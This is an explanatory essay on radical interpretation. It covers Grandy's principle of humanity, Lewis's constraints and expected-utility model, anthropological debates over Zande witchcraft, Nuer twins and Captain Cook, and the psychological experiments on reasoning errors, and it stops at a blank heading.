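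A translator who considers only the sentence should choose the man in the garden. Grandy thought this was plainly the wrong answer. Paul's mistake about the man in front of him is easy to explain. In Gibson's version, he mishears someone calling the man a philatelist. But nothing could have given him an opinion about the man in the garden. Grandy preferred to attribute "an explicable falsehood" to Paul rather than "a mysterious truth".

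The case also shows why Grandy cared about prediction. If Paul wants to discuss Plato, he will walk up to the man in front of him. A translator who chose the other reading would wrongly expect him to go out to the garden.

This is a good objection to the rule of interpreting each sentence separately so that it comes out true, but few people have defended that rule. Siantonas doubts that even Quine, whom Grandy was criticizing, held it. A defender of charity can count all of Paul's beliefs, as in Ana's case. Paul also thinks that the man is a few feet away and is wearing a green tie, and these beliefs are true only of the man he sees.

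A variation makes the case harder for the defender. Suppose Paul only glimpses the man through a doorway and forms just four opinions: that the man has a martini, is a philosopher, is tall, and is the person Paul just saw. In fact the man is short and was standing on a step, while the philosopher in the garden is tall. Two of the four opinions are true of the man in the doorway, and three are true of the man in the garden, yet Paul is surely still thinking about the man in the doorway. The defender can give extra weight to Paul's belief that he just saw the man, which seems sensible, but that belief deserves extra weight because Paul formed the other three opinions by seeing the man.

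The case also doesn't show that the verdict depends on likeness to us. McGinn could reach Grandy's verdict from the fact that Paul has seen one man and not the other, without comparing Paul to anyone. Grandy himself explained the verdict with what he called a causal theory of belief, on which people have beliefs about physical objects only if they have had some causal contact with them, however indirect. He then argued that knowledge and reference require contact too. In his account, the principle of humanity is the reason for accepting the causal rule, and the causal rule determines whom Paul means.

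The causal rule needs some limits. Anyone can believe that the oldest person in Peru is over a hundred without any contact with her. If Paul knew that the host invited only philosophers, he could likewise believe that whoever was in the garden was a philosopher. But he couldn't have an opinion about that man in particular, as he does about the man he is looking at.

### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis's problem about Karl was a variation on Davidson's. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use the physical facts about what happens inside Karl's head. Lewis's interpreter must specify Karl's beliefs and desires both as we would express them and as Karl would. Lewis proposed six principles that a solution should satisfy, and warned that some might be redundant and that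 he might have left others out.

Two of Lewis's principles apply to beliefs and desires. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, it should be a good thing, given those beliefs and desires, for it to go up at that moment. Lewis described only the arm's physical movement, because describing Karl as signing a cheque would already attribute an intention to him.

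Two more principles apply to meanings. The Principle of Truthfulness requires the meanings of Karl's words to fit a convention he shares with the people he talks to. In Karl's language, which is much like pig Latin, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, believe there is a lion when he hears it, and expect others to do the same. The Principle of Generativity requires a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, to give the meanings of all his sentences.

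The last two principles connect Karl's language with his attitudes. According to the Manifestation Principle, Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to lie or keep a secret. According to the Triangle Principle, his beliefs should be the same in whichever language we express them. For example, if "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" means in his language that snow is white, Karl can't be sure that the sentence is true while doubting that snow is white.

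Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true and worked out meanings and beliefs together. Lewis was inclined to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, and to work out the meanings afterwards. He treated speech as just one more kind of behaviour, and thought Davidson's approach put too much emphasis on language and too little on what people do without speaking. If Karl sees a lion and climbs a tree, an interpreter can learn a good deal about his beliefs before she understands a word he says. At this stage she applies charity directly to his beliefs, without counting sentences.

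### What Karl ought to believe

The crude form of Lewis's Principle of Charity would give Karl the same beliefs and desires as ours, as far as the other principles allow. Lewis quoted Davidson's earlier remark about trying to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". But Lewis thought it would be more charitable to allow for the ways Karl's life might have misled him. An interpreter should not attribute our beliefs to Karl if he has had no reason to share them, and she should attribute to him the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.

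Lewis made this more precise by supposing that Karl and we share a method of reasoning from evidence, which we can call M, and a set of basic values, V. The interpretation should then satisfy four conditions:

- M applied to our evidence gives approximately our beliefs.
- M applied to Karl's evidence gives approximately Karl's beliefs.
- V combined with our beliefs gives approximately our desires.
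- V combined with Karl's beliefs gives approximately Karl's desires.

Suppose Karl has seen hundreds of swans, all of them black, and has never heard of any other kind. We have seen both white and black swans. The same habit of generalizing from experience leads us to believe that swans come in both colours and leads Karl to believe that they are all black. He is wrong, but an interpretation that attributed the true belief to him would be worse, because he could not have learned about white swans. Similarly, if Karl has a fever and believes that a certain tea cures it, his desire for the tea and our desire for an antibiotic can come from the same wish to be well.

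The word "approximately" allows for differences in upbringing, which can affect the method and the values themselves. Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel.

This kind of charity leads to the same conclusion about Paul as Grandy's principle of humanity. Paul has evidence about the man in front of him but none about the man in the garden, so no sensible method would lead him to a belief about the second man. Lewis later used the name "principles of humanity" for limits on what an interpreter may reasonably take someone to believe and want.

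One worry is that an interpreter can judge what Karl ought to believe only by her own opinions. Lewis replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer for an interpreter, who can do no better than her best judgement. It is less satisfying as an account of what makes Karl believe one thing rather than another, because his beliefs presumably don't change when we change our minds about good reasoning. Siantonas finds a more objective standard in Lewis's later work, namely what it is rational for Karl to think.

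### How two sets of beliefs and desires explain one act

Grandy doubted that people use decision theory to understand each other. Lewis thought that, without the frills, it was "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", even if most people had never seen it written down. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, sets out a simplified model that Lewis published in 1983. Let P(h) be Karl's credence in a hypothesis h, which is how probable he thinks it is on a scale from 0 to 1. When he receives evidence e, his new credence in h is the proportion of his old credence in e that also went to h:

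P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

Let U(a, s) be how much Karl values the result of doing act a when the world is in state s. If his act makes no difference to which state the world is in, the expected utility of the act is the average of these values, weighted by how probable he thinks each state is:

EU(a) = P(s₁ | e) × U(a, s₁) + P(s₂ | e) × U(a, s₂) + …

An interpretation fits what Karl does if no alternative has a higher expected utility for him.

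Now suppose that Karl has a blue cup and a white cup in front of him. He knows that one contains coffee and the other contains mud, but he can't see into them. He has just watched someone pour what looked like coffee into the blue cup, and he picks up the blue cup. Here are four combinations of beliefs and desires that an interpreter might consider:

| Karl's credence that the blue cup has the coffee | What he wants to drink | EU of taking blue | EU of taking white | Fits what he does? |
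|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Coffee (worth 10; mud worth 0) | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Mud (worth 10; coffee worth 0) | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Mud (worth 10; coffee worth 0) | 1 | 9 | No |
| 0.1 | Coffee (worth 10; mud worth 0) | 1 | 9 | No |

The expected utility of taking the blue cup is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 in the first row and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the second. The interpreter can exclude the last two rows because they don't fit what Karl did, but the first two explain it equally well. A strange belief and a strange desire cancel each other out, as they did when Kurt put up his umbrella.

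She can make progress by asking how the mud drinker came to have such a low credence that the blue cup contains coffee. Suppose Karl thinks that what he saw was nine times as likely if coffee was going into the blue cup as if mud was. If he started with a credence of 0.5, he will finish with 0.9. To finish with 0.1, he must have started with about 0.012 (1/82), which means he was almost certain before anybody poured anything that the blue cup would contain the mud.

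That would be an odd thing to be sure of, and the interpreter could also test it. If Karl had seen the coffee go into the white cup, a normal coffee drinker would have taken the white cup, but this mud drinker would have been even surer that the mud was in the blue cup and taken that one. The 1983 model covers both what Karl actually does and what he would do in response to any evidence, so an interpreter can use it to tell these two people apart.

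It can't exclude a mud drinker who interprets evidence backwards. He starts with a credence of 0.5, like the coffee drinker, but thinks that something that looks like coffee is nine times as likely to be mud as coffee. He takes whichever cup he sees it poured into, blue or white, just as someone who wants coffee and trusts their eyes would.

To exclude him, the interpreter has to insist that Karl has reasonable starting assumptions and reasonable basic desires. Lewis, quoted by Elliott, wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". A potter may want mud, but he wants it for making pots. It would be equally hard to understand someone who took the look of coffee as a sign of mud, unless people had been tricking him for years. Elliott adds that Lewis ruled out gerrymandered desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday.

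These limits require substantive rationality, not just consistency. The backwards mud drinker is consistent, and his beliefs and desires give him excellent reasons for what he does. Later theories that maximize rationality in interpretation keep this requirement.

A rule that counts true beliefs would also exclude interpreting Karl as a mud drinker, as long as the blue cup really contains coffee. But suppose the person pouring was a practical joker and the brown liquid is mud. The mud drinker's belief that the cup contains mud is now true, and the coffee drinker's belief that it contains coffee is false, so on this point the rule favours saying that Karl wants mud and knows where to find it. Under Lewis's principle, we should still say that Karl wants coffee and that somebody has fooled him, because he has the same evidence as before when he reaches for the cup.

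Critics often accuse Lewis of portraying people as more rational than they are, but Elliott thinks they misread him. Lewis took the mathematical model to describe an ideal that people approximate by taking shortcuts. He thought common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality", which allows for much foolishness.

### Likeness and reasonableness

Most of us think that our own way of reasoning is fairly sensible, so we can easily overlook the fact that humanity contains two different ideas. One is that other people think as we do. The other is that they think as they should. (Dennett later distinguished projective from normative principles of interpretation along these lines.)

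Grandy's principle is based on other people's likeness to us. As Siantonas reads it, if we would believe something unreasonable in another person's place, we should attribute that belief to them. Gibson agrees that nothing Grandy wrote restricts the principle to good reasoning. Lewis's principle of charity is mainly about what Karl, the person being interpreted, ought to believe, but Lewis explained this partly by what we would believe in Karl's place. He once wrote of errors that "we would have made, or should have made", without choosing between the two.

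The two ideas conflict when we would not be reasonable ourselves. Suppose the police find a stolen watch in the bedroom of Vera's son and show her a film of him taking it. She says, "He didn't do it." She may believe this, or she may be lying to protect him. Everything else she does, such as hiring a lawyer and refusing to discuss the film, fits both explanations. An interpreter who asks what it is reasonable to believe after seeing the film will conclude that Vera is lying. If he asks instead what he would believe in her place, he may realise that he could never believe his own daughter had stolen something, and conclude that Vera is sincere.

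Likeness seems to be the better guide here. Parents do deceive themselves about their children, so it is a poor reason for calling Vera a liar that her belief would be unreasonable.

In some cases, though, likeness is the worse guide. A man who is terrified of flying has read the accident figures, but still believes he is about to die whenever the plane shakes. The woman next to him has read the same figures and carries on with her crossword. If he uses himself as the model, he will wrongly conclude that she also expects to die and is hiding it. He would do better to ask what the figures make it reasonable to believe, which would lead him to realise that she thinks the plane is safe.

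Grandy could reply that "our own" pattern of thought means the pattern of people in general, not that of one nervous passenger. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made a similar change to his own theory for a different reason. He had come to think that it was a mistake to ask about Karl alone, and he compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In every working calculator of a certain model, a particular hardware state stores the number 6099241494. One machine has a manufacturing defect, so the state lacks its usual effects. Lewis thought that the faulty machine still stores the number when it is in that state, because the state stores that number in calculators of its kind. Likewise, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that amounts to this belief in most human beings, even if nobody would attribute the belief to him from his case alone.

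Lewis acknowledged that this has an uncomfortable consequence. Karl's beliefs would depend partly on what goes on in other people, although they seem to depend only on him. Lewis accepted this as a compromise because he wanted to allow for people whose mental states fail to play their normal roles, as long as such people are exceptional.

Taking people in general as the model helps with the woman on the plane, since most passengers are not terrified. But if most were, an interpreter who relied on likeness would misread her again, even though the accident figures would be just as reassuring. The standard of reasonableness also needs some correction. An interpreter who wants to allow that Vera may be sincere can point out that Lewis expected only a modicum of rationality from people. But neither he nor Grandy explained how much irrationality an interpreter should accept before looking for another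 reading.

Interpretationists face a further difficulty if their standard requires the subject to be like the interpreter. Gibson discusses John Heil's objection to any version of charity that requires agreement with the interpreter. If a person has beliefs only because they suitably match an interpreter's, then the interpreter has beliefs only because they match a second interpreter's, and so on without end. Grandy's principle seems open to the same objection, because it compares the subject's pattern of thought with "our own". A standard of reasonableness avoids this regress because it does not refer to anyone else's beliefs. Grandy could ignore the problem while he was only advising translators, since they already have beliefs, but a philosopher who uses his principle to define belief cannot.

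## 1962–1982: Making sense of Zande witchcraft and other unfamiliar beliefs

Grandy and Lewis tested their rules on imaginary people who had each made a small mistake. Anthropologists interpret whole communities, whose members sometimes say things that sound impossible. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and anthropologists argued about how to understand two such cases reported by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. The argument began before Grandy named the principle of humanity, but it involved the same choice between interpreting people as saying something true and interpreting them as making a mistake that can be explained.

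### The Zande poison oracle

Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and published a book about their witchcraft beliefs in 1937. The Azande blamed witchcraft for most illnesses and accidents, but they knew about ordinary causes too. If an old granary fell on people sitting in its shade, they knew that termites had eaten through the posts. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those particular people were underneath.

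To find out who was responsible, they could consult the poison oracle. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes the poison as similar to strychnine and made from the root of a creeper. One man gave it to a chicken while another told the poison to kill the bird if, say, a certain neighbour had made his wife ill, and otherwise to spare it. He then reversed the instruction for a second chicken. If the first died and the second lived, the neighbour was guilty. Anyone could appeal the verdict to the king's oracle, which used the same technique, according to *Spiders In and Out of Court*.

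Sometimes both chickens died, or the oracle's answer turned out to be wrong. The Azande agreed that this needed explaining, and might say that someone had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, or that a witch had spoiled the poison. These explanations discredited one consultation but not the oracle. As the sociologist Steven Lukes notes in *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (2000), Evans-Pritchard found twenty-two reasons why the Azande did not notice that their magic was futile. One was that they often used it to bring about things that would probably have happened anyway, such as rain in the rainy season. Evans-Pritchard consulted the oracle himself, and thought it as good a way of running his household as any he knew.

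He also found what looked like a contradiction. The Azande believed that a witch had a physical substance in his belly, which relatives could look for after his death, and that a man inherited it from his father. If so, proof that one man was a witch should mean that his father, his brothers and eventually every man in his clan were witches too. The Azande could follow this reasoning, but they didn't accept the conclusion. A proven witch's relatives might say that he was a bastard, or that a man's inherited witchcraft could stay "cool" and harmless all his life. Evans-Pritchard thought that they mostly left the problem alone because they had no theoretical interest in it. They asked the oracle whether a particular man was causing a particular illness, and never needed to know whether his whole clan were witches.

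### Three ways to read a strange belief

Evans-Pritchard's other report came from the Nuer, cattle herders who also live in what is now South Sudan. They told him, as if it were an obvious fact, that a human twin is a bird, not just that twins are like birds. But they did not think that twins had beaks or feathers. Evans-Pritchard explained in 1956 that the Nuer associated both twins and birds with Spirit, their name for God, and called both "people of the above". When a baby twin died, they said that it had flown away.

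The two principles agree about the Nuer saying that twins are birds. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will read it as a symbolic statement about twins' relationship to God, because that reading makes the Nuer right. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity will do the same, because the Nuer can see twins clearly and nothing in their lives could explain a literal mistake. Quine, who blamed apparent contradictions on bad translation, would also have looked for another meaning.

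The oracle is harder to interpret symbolically, because the Azande seem to have used it to find out who was guilty. On a symbolic reading, a man who accuses his neighbour of witchcraft may only be expressing resentment, and his accusation is true if he does resent him. This reading would keep many Zande statements from being false, but it makes it hard to explain why anyone would poison a second chicken to check the first result.

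A defender of charity can accept that the Azande were wrong about witches, since a few such errors would hardly affect the total of their true beliefs. But then that total does little to help an interpreter decide what they thought about witches. The principle of humanity is more useful here, because it's easy to understand why people would trust the oracle even though the belief is false. A child who grows up among adults who all trust it, and who have a sensible-sounding explanation whenever it fails, will probably trust it too.

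A charitable interpreter will welcome the idea of "cool" witchcraft because it removes the contradiction in Zande beliefs about inherited witchcraft. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can also take the idea seriously, but needn't assume that every Zande had thought of it. Most people leave some of their beliefs unreconciled. A man may say that everybody tells lies and that his mother never told one, and go for years without noticing the conflict. If the Azande had equally little occasion to think about whole clans, their beliefs really were inconsistent, and it is easy to understand why.

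The anthropologist Christopher Crocker found evidence that can help with such choices when he went back to the Bororo of central Brazil, who were famous for saying "We are red macaws." He learned that only the men said this. Bororo women kept macaws as pets, and Bororo men lived in their wives' houses and depended on women in other ways. The men were making an ironic comment on their own position. Crocker could also show that they meant other statements, about spirits, literally. He based his symbolic reading on who used the saying and what macaws meant to them, not just on the fact that the literal reading was false.

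### Gellner's warning

The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner thought that his colleagues were too ready to find sense in what people told them. His *Concepts and Society* (1970, first published in 1962) argues against what he called "contextual charity". An anthropologist who has decided in advance that a doctrine must be sensible, and who can consult as much context as he likes, can nearly always find a sensible meaning for it.

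Gellner invented a society whose members use the word "boble" for anyone who is brave, upright and generous, and also for anyone who holds a certain office, however he behaves. A charitable interpreter will decide that "boble" has two meanings, as "bank" does in English, and every sentence containing it will then make sense. But he'll have missed that office-holders get the respect due to virtue without having to be virtuous, much as European nobles once did. This works only because nobody separates the two meanings.

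Gellner also gave a real example, from the Berbers of central Morocco. Certain holy men there settled disputes between tribes. The tribesmen believed that God had chosen these men and that their generosity and peacefulness showed it. Gellner thought the tribesmen chose the men themselves, by treating some candidates as holy and bringing them gifts, and a man who received enough gifts could afford to be generous. The holy men would have had less authority if everyone had understood this. An interpreter who translated "God chose him" as "we chose him" would make the sentence true but couldn't explain why people obeyed.

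This is a strong objection to looking for true meanings. It also applies to careless uses of the principle of humanity, because an interpreter may think of a flattering explanation and stop there. But the principle doesn't require one. People anywhere can be confused in ways that benefit someone, so the interpreter can attribute the confusion to the Berbers and explain it by its usefulness.

### Winch and a different standard of reality

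Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, took the opposite approach in a 1964 essay. Evans-Pritchard had concluded that witches, as the Azande conceived them, could not exist. Winch objected that this conclusion used the scientific idea of reality to judge a practice that wasn't science. He thought that how people use a language shows what counts as real. For example, we have to look at religious uses of language to find out what it means to say that God is real.

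Winch treated the apparent contradiction the same way. He argued that the Azande were not trying to build a theory of witchcraft, so a European who pushed their remarks to a conclusion they never drew had misunderstood them. He borrowed Wittgenstein's example of a game that is spoiled for anyone who learns a simple trick by which the first player can always win. But the Azande carried on as before after hearing Evans-Pritchard's argument about clans, which suggested to Winch that they had been playing a different game from the one Evans-Pritchard had in mind.

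Winch suggested that Zande magic might be a way of coming to terms with misfortune. A farmer who performs a rite over his crops may be recognising that they could fail whatever he does, and the rite may help him go on living with neighbours he suspects of wishing him harm. Winch argued that we may have to extend our own idea of what is intelligible to understand this, starting from matters that concern every society, such as birth, death and sex.

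He denied that he was a relativist, and accepted that people's ideas must be checkable against something independent of them. But as Lukes points out, he also thought that only an investigation of Zande life could show what counted as consistency for the Azande. This makes it hard to see how they could be wrong about witchcraft in general, rather than about a particular witch.

In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1973), a reply to Winch's essay of the same title, Mounce objected that Winch had shown only that Zande magic might make sense, not that it did. This seems right. A crop rite could express acceptance of misfortune, or be an attempt to make crops grow, or both, and one would have to find out what farmers did when it failed. Winch still has defenders. In *Zande Magic and the Dawkins Delusion*, Dennis and Rooke use his method to look for points where a writer on the Azande has tacitly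 made an assumption that the analysis did not need.

### Hollis and Lukes on the common core

Martin Hollis and Steven Lukes both answered Winch in 1967, in consecutive essays in *Archives européennes de sociologie*. Hollis asked how an anthropologist could ever begin to translate. Like Quine's linguist with the rabbit, she has to start with things that everyone present can see, and assume that people say roughly what she would say about them. She can't start with beliefs about spirits, because she has no way of telling when people are talking about spirits. Hollis called the first translations a "bridgehead", and everything she later learns about ritual depends on them.

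Hollis gave the example of some Yoruba in West Africa who carried boxes covered with cowrie shells and apparently said the boxes were their heads or souls. He asked whether this was an interesting fact or a bad translation. An anthropologist who has already learned the words for "box" and "head" from everyday conversation can investigate which it is. But if she suspected that the Yoruba saw even boxes and heads in a wholly different way, she would have no basis for deciding.

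Lukes argued that some standards are universal and others depend on context. He thought any people with a language must distinguish truth from falsehood and must see that accepting a statement excludes accepting its denial. Otherwise, we'd have no grounds for saying that they had a language or beliefs. But a society may also have its own rules about which beliefs can go together, what counts as a good reason, and who is entitled to an opinion. We need these local standards to see why the Nuer think it right to call a twin a bird. Lukes thought we also need the universal ones to ask why people who can reason well have never criticised a particular belief.

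In 1982 the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor criticized the idea of a bridgehead, arguing that even simple remarks about animals depend on local ways of classifying things. The Karam of New Guinea have a word, "yakt", that a visitor might translate as "bird" after hearing it used for a few birds. But it also covers bats and excludes the cassowary, a large flightless bird.

This shows that a first translation can be wrong, but not that the anthropologist and the Karam have nothing in common to start from. She discovered her mistake by noticing that they applied the word to a bat that they could all see. Hollis needs only translations that are mostly right and open to correction. But even a secure bridgehead settles very little about how to interpret what people say about witches.

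### Why some theorists preferred humanity

Graham Macdonald and Philip Pettit took up this difficulty in *Semantics and Social Science* (1981), and Lukes did so in an essay the following year. All three preferred the principle of humanity to the principle of charity. Lukes later summarised the principle of humanity as advice to count people right unless we can't explain their being right, or can better explain their being wrong.

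Suppose a translator decides that the Zande word for witchcraft substance means "intestinal infection". A surprising number of Zande statements would then be true, including that the substance is in the belly, that it can harm other people, and that nobody can see it in the living. But the Azande of the 1920s had no microscopes or other way to discover that invisible organisms caused disease, so it would be harder to explain how they were right than how they were wrong. The principle of humanity therefore gives the translator a reason to reject "infection", even though the number of statements it makes true is some reason to keep it.

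The advice also suits what anthropologists and historians want to know. A historian of the European witch trials wants to know how educated judges came to hold their beliefs about witches, and can explain this without treating any of those beliefs as true. The principle also keeps the common core that Hollis and Lukes had defended in 1967, since it would be very hard to explain how a whole people could be wrong about whether there was a cow in front of them.

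### Sperber's dragon

One Saturday in August 1969, an old man called Filate came to see the French anthropologist Dan Sperber, who was living among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia. Filate was very excited and wanted Sperber to kill a dragon that had a heart of gold and a single horn on the back of its neck, and lived no more than two days' walk away. Sperber liked and respected Filate, who was neither senile nor drunk. He could find no hidden meaning in the request. The dragon also didn't explain anything that would otherwise have puzzled the Dorze, in the way that witchcraft explained a falling granary to the Azande.

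Sperber published the story in 1982, with a proposal about what kind of belief this was. Some beliefs work as plain knowledge. Someone who knows there is a cow in the yard can combine this with everything else she knows, and will notice if something conflicts with it. Other beliefs are about a statement. Someone hears on the news that "stagflation" has become the main problem of Western economies. He isn't sure what stagflation is, but he trusts the newsreader, so he believes that whatever the statement means is true. He can repeat and defend it, though he only half understands it.

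It is rational to accept a statement on trust without fully understanding it. Children learn much of what they know this way, and most adults who say that space is curved couldn't explain what they mean. Sperber thought that the strange beliefs in anthropologists' reports were usually of this kind. People accept them because wise or respected people say them, and when questioned further, they often answer that the ancestors knew. On his view, the Nuer accepted a traditional saying about twins and birds whose interpretation remained open. They didn't mistake twins for birds or have a precise symbolic meaning in mind.

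The idea fits some reports well. The Fataleka of the Solomon Islands say that the earth is the fifth of nine layers, with people's reflections in the third, flutes in the fourth, crocodiles in the seventh and nothing in the eighth. An anthropologist who collected their comments found that nobody explained how the layers were related. Presumably the Fataleka learned this from their elders and never had to work out the details, so it would be a waste of effort to search for a meaning that made it true, or for observations that could have led someone to it.

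It fits the Azande less well. They used the oracle to settle serious accusations, had a detailed procedure for checking its answers, and knew how to explain its failures. Even Filate wanted a man with a gun to walk for two days. Sperber guessed that Filate had heard about the dragon from a trader and hadn't told his neighbours because they would have laughed at him, but he admitted that he never found out what Filate really thought.

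Other anthropologists also had doubts. In *Giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs*, Sharp (1987) drew on a Chipewyan community in Canada to argue that Sperber had reduced such beliefs to the workings of a mind modelled on a computer. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber later renamed his two attitudes "intuitive" and "reflective", and said he had failed to persuade his friend, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch. According to *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, Bloch thinks people can hold a half-understood belief intuitively, without reflecting on who told them. If he's right, such beliefs may influence what people do much more than Sperber expected.

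Sperber's proposal supports the principle of humanity more than the principle of charity. An interpreter who asks how people came to say something should also ask what sort of commitment they have to it. She knows from her own life that a person can be strongly committed to a sentence without quite knowing what it means.

### Whose idea of what makes sense?

Critics have called the principle of charity a form of intellectual imperialism, because the interpreter assumes that everyone shares her outlook. According to Dresner, Robert Wachbroit replied in 1987 that other people need only see the world much as the interpreter would have seen it in their position. This is very close to the principle of humanity. But critics can repeat the charge, because the interpreter must still rely on her own sense of what it would be natural to think in that position.

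An interpreter can improve her sense of what is intelligible. Evans-Pritchard found Zande explanations of misfortune strange when he arrived, but after a while he was applying the idea of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did. He didn't have to believe in witches to do this. Anyone who follows the principle of humanity can therefore take Winch's advice to extend our idea of what is intelligible, even if she rejects his view of reality. Susan Hurley made a related point in defence of charity. In Dresner's account, the principle of charity guarantees only that understanding is possible, not that it will come quickly.

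The principle can still mislead an interpreter. If she finds a belief unintelligible after years of trying, she is supposed to keep suspecting her translation, but the people she is studying may simply be less like her than she thought.

A dispute about Captain Cook tested these replies in the 1990s. Cook reached Hawaii in late 1778, during the festival that celebrated the yearly return of the god Lono from across the sea. His ships sailed around the island clockwise, as the procession carrying Lono's image did. The Hawaiians wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms in the posture of the image, and fed him pig. He left, but a mast broke, and when he came back after the festival season, they killed him.

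Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had taken Cook for a form of Lono. Gananath Obeyesekere thought this was a European myth about gullible natives. He doubted that sensible people could mistake a man for one of their own gods when he didn't look Polynesian or speak their language. He thought the ceremony had made Cook a chief. Sahlins answered that Hawaiian gods came from beyond the horizon, so Cook's foreignness was no objection. Sahlins concluded that different cultures have different rationalities.

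Lukes rejected that conclusion for much the same reasons he had given in 1967. The Hawaiians could reason and recognise a human being when they saw one, and Sahlins could not have described their beliefs so well otherwise. But Lukes preferred Sahlins's way of interpreting them. Obeyesekere kept replacing the strange with the familiar, which reminded Lukes of the advice he had once taken from Davidson and Grandy. Lukes said that Obeyesekere had convinced him he was wrong, and he withdrew his support for both principles as guides to anthropology.

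Lukes was perhaps too hard on Grandy. An interpreter who asks only what she would find hard to believe will probably side with Obeyesekere. But if she asks what she would think after a lifetime of expecting a god to arrive from over the sea at that time of year, Sahlins's reading makes good sense. The principle of humanity alone doesn't settle which reading is right, because honouring a powerful visitor as a chief would also be intelligible. Sahlins himself allowed that the Hawaiians need not all have thought the same. To get further, an interpreter has to examine the surviving accounts, many of which come from Cook's crew or from Hawaiians who wrote under the influence of missionaries.

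## 1977–1993: Evidence that people reason badly and misjudge other minds

The argument about the Azande largely assumed that educated Westerners reason well. Psychologists had been testing this assumption since the 1960s, and their results raised a problem for the view that an interpreter should presume people are rational. Other experiments raised a problem for the principle of humanity, because they showed that people often misjudge others when they use themselves as a guide.

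### Four cards and a bank teller

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, invented a puzzle called the selection task. The philosopher Stephen Stich describes one version in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). There are four cards, each with a left half and a right half, and a mask covers one half of each card. The visible halves look like this:

- Card A has a circle on the left.
- Card B has no circle on the left.
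- Card C has a circle on the right.
- Card D has no circle on the right.

The students had to say which masks they would need to remove to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always comes with a circle on the right. The correct answer is A and D. Card A breaks the rule if its right half is blank, and card D breaks it if its left half has a circle. Nothing under the mask on card C could break the rule. Only five of the 128 university students, or 4%, answered correctly. Most of the others chose A and C, or A alone.

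Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird then asked some of the people who had chosen only A to take the masks off both A and D. There was a circle under each, so card D broke the rule. Many agreed that it did but still insisted that they had only needed to see card A.

People do far better when the rule is familiar. When the experimenters used envelopes and the rule that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly.

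Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an equally famous problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice, and she went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Of 142 students, 85% chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be the more probable one. If T is "Linda is a bank teller" and F is "Linda is a feminist", then

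P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F | T) ≤ P(T)

For example, if Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and an 80% chance of being a feminist if she is a bank teller, she has only a 4% chance of being both. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people instead judge how closely Linda resembles their idea of a bank teller or a feminist. In an earlier experiment that Stich reports, people who read a description of a man thought he was more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer.

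A charitable interpreter may suspect that the students, offered "a bank teller" and "a bank teller and a feminist", took the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The popular answer would then be sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still made the mistake. The charitable reading may explain some of the students' answers, but it can't explain most of them.

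### Cohen's defence of human reason

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that normal people are irrational. He accepted that they make mistakes but denied that the mistakes reveal any fault in their underlying ability to reason.

Cohen argued that the evidence for which ways of reasoning are good must ultimately come from people's intuitions about particular inferences. A logician looks for the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions, and disregards a few that don't fit. A psychologist describing people's ability to reason has to explain the same intuitions, and will simplify them in the same way. The two will therefore arrive at the same rules, so people's ability must match the rules they ought to follow. If someone breaks the rules, the cause must be something like inattention or a poor memory, just as a tired Frenchman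 may make a grammatical slip even though he still knows French.

The experiments partly support Cohen. People who fail with circles but succeed with stamps seem to have an ability that the circles don't bring out. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that far fewer people get the Linda problem wrong when they are asked how many of a hundred women like her are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

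Stich thought the comparison with grammar worked against Cohen. French and Korean speakers know different grammars, and nobody asks which grammar is correct. If people's reasoning abilities also differ, Cohen's method will produce several sets of rules, and he needs to say which one people ought to follow. He could say that each person's own rules are right for that person, but then a gambler who is sure a coin is due to land tails would be reasoning well by his own rules. Or he could choose the rules that most people follow, but those may be bad rules. Stich thought that when we criticise someone's reasoning, we rely on the judgement of experts in that kind of reasoning.

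In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), the philosopher Thagard and the psychologist Nisbett added that standards of reasoning improve. Statistics, unlike English grammar, is much better than it was 400 years ago, and its inventors often had to overrule their own intuitions. Thagard and Nisbett also pointed out that students without statistical training vary widely in how well they reason about everyday problems, and that such training helps.

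Cohen could answer that training only helps people use an ability they already have. Many people see their mistake about Linda once someone draws them a diagram. But even if Cohen is right, his argument is of little use to an interpreter, who needs to know what a person believes now. A student may be able to see that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and still believe the opposite.

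### Five levels of charity

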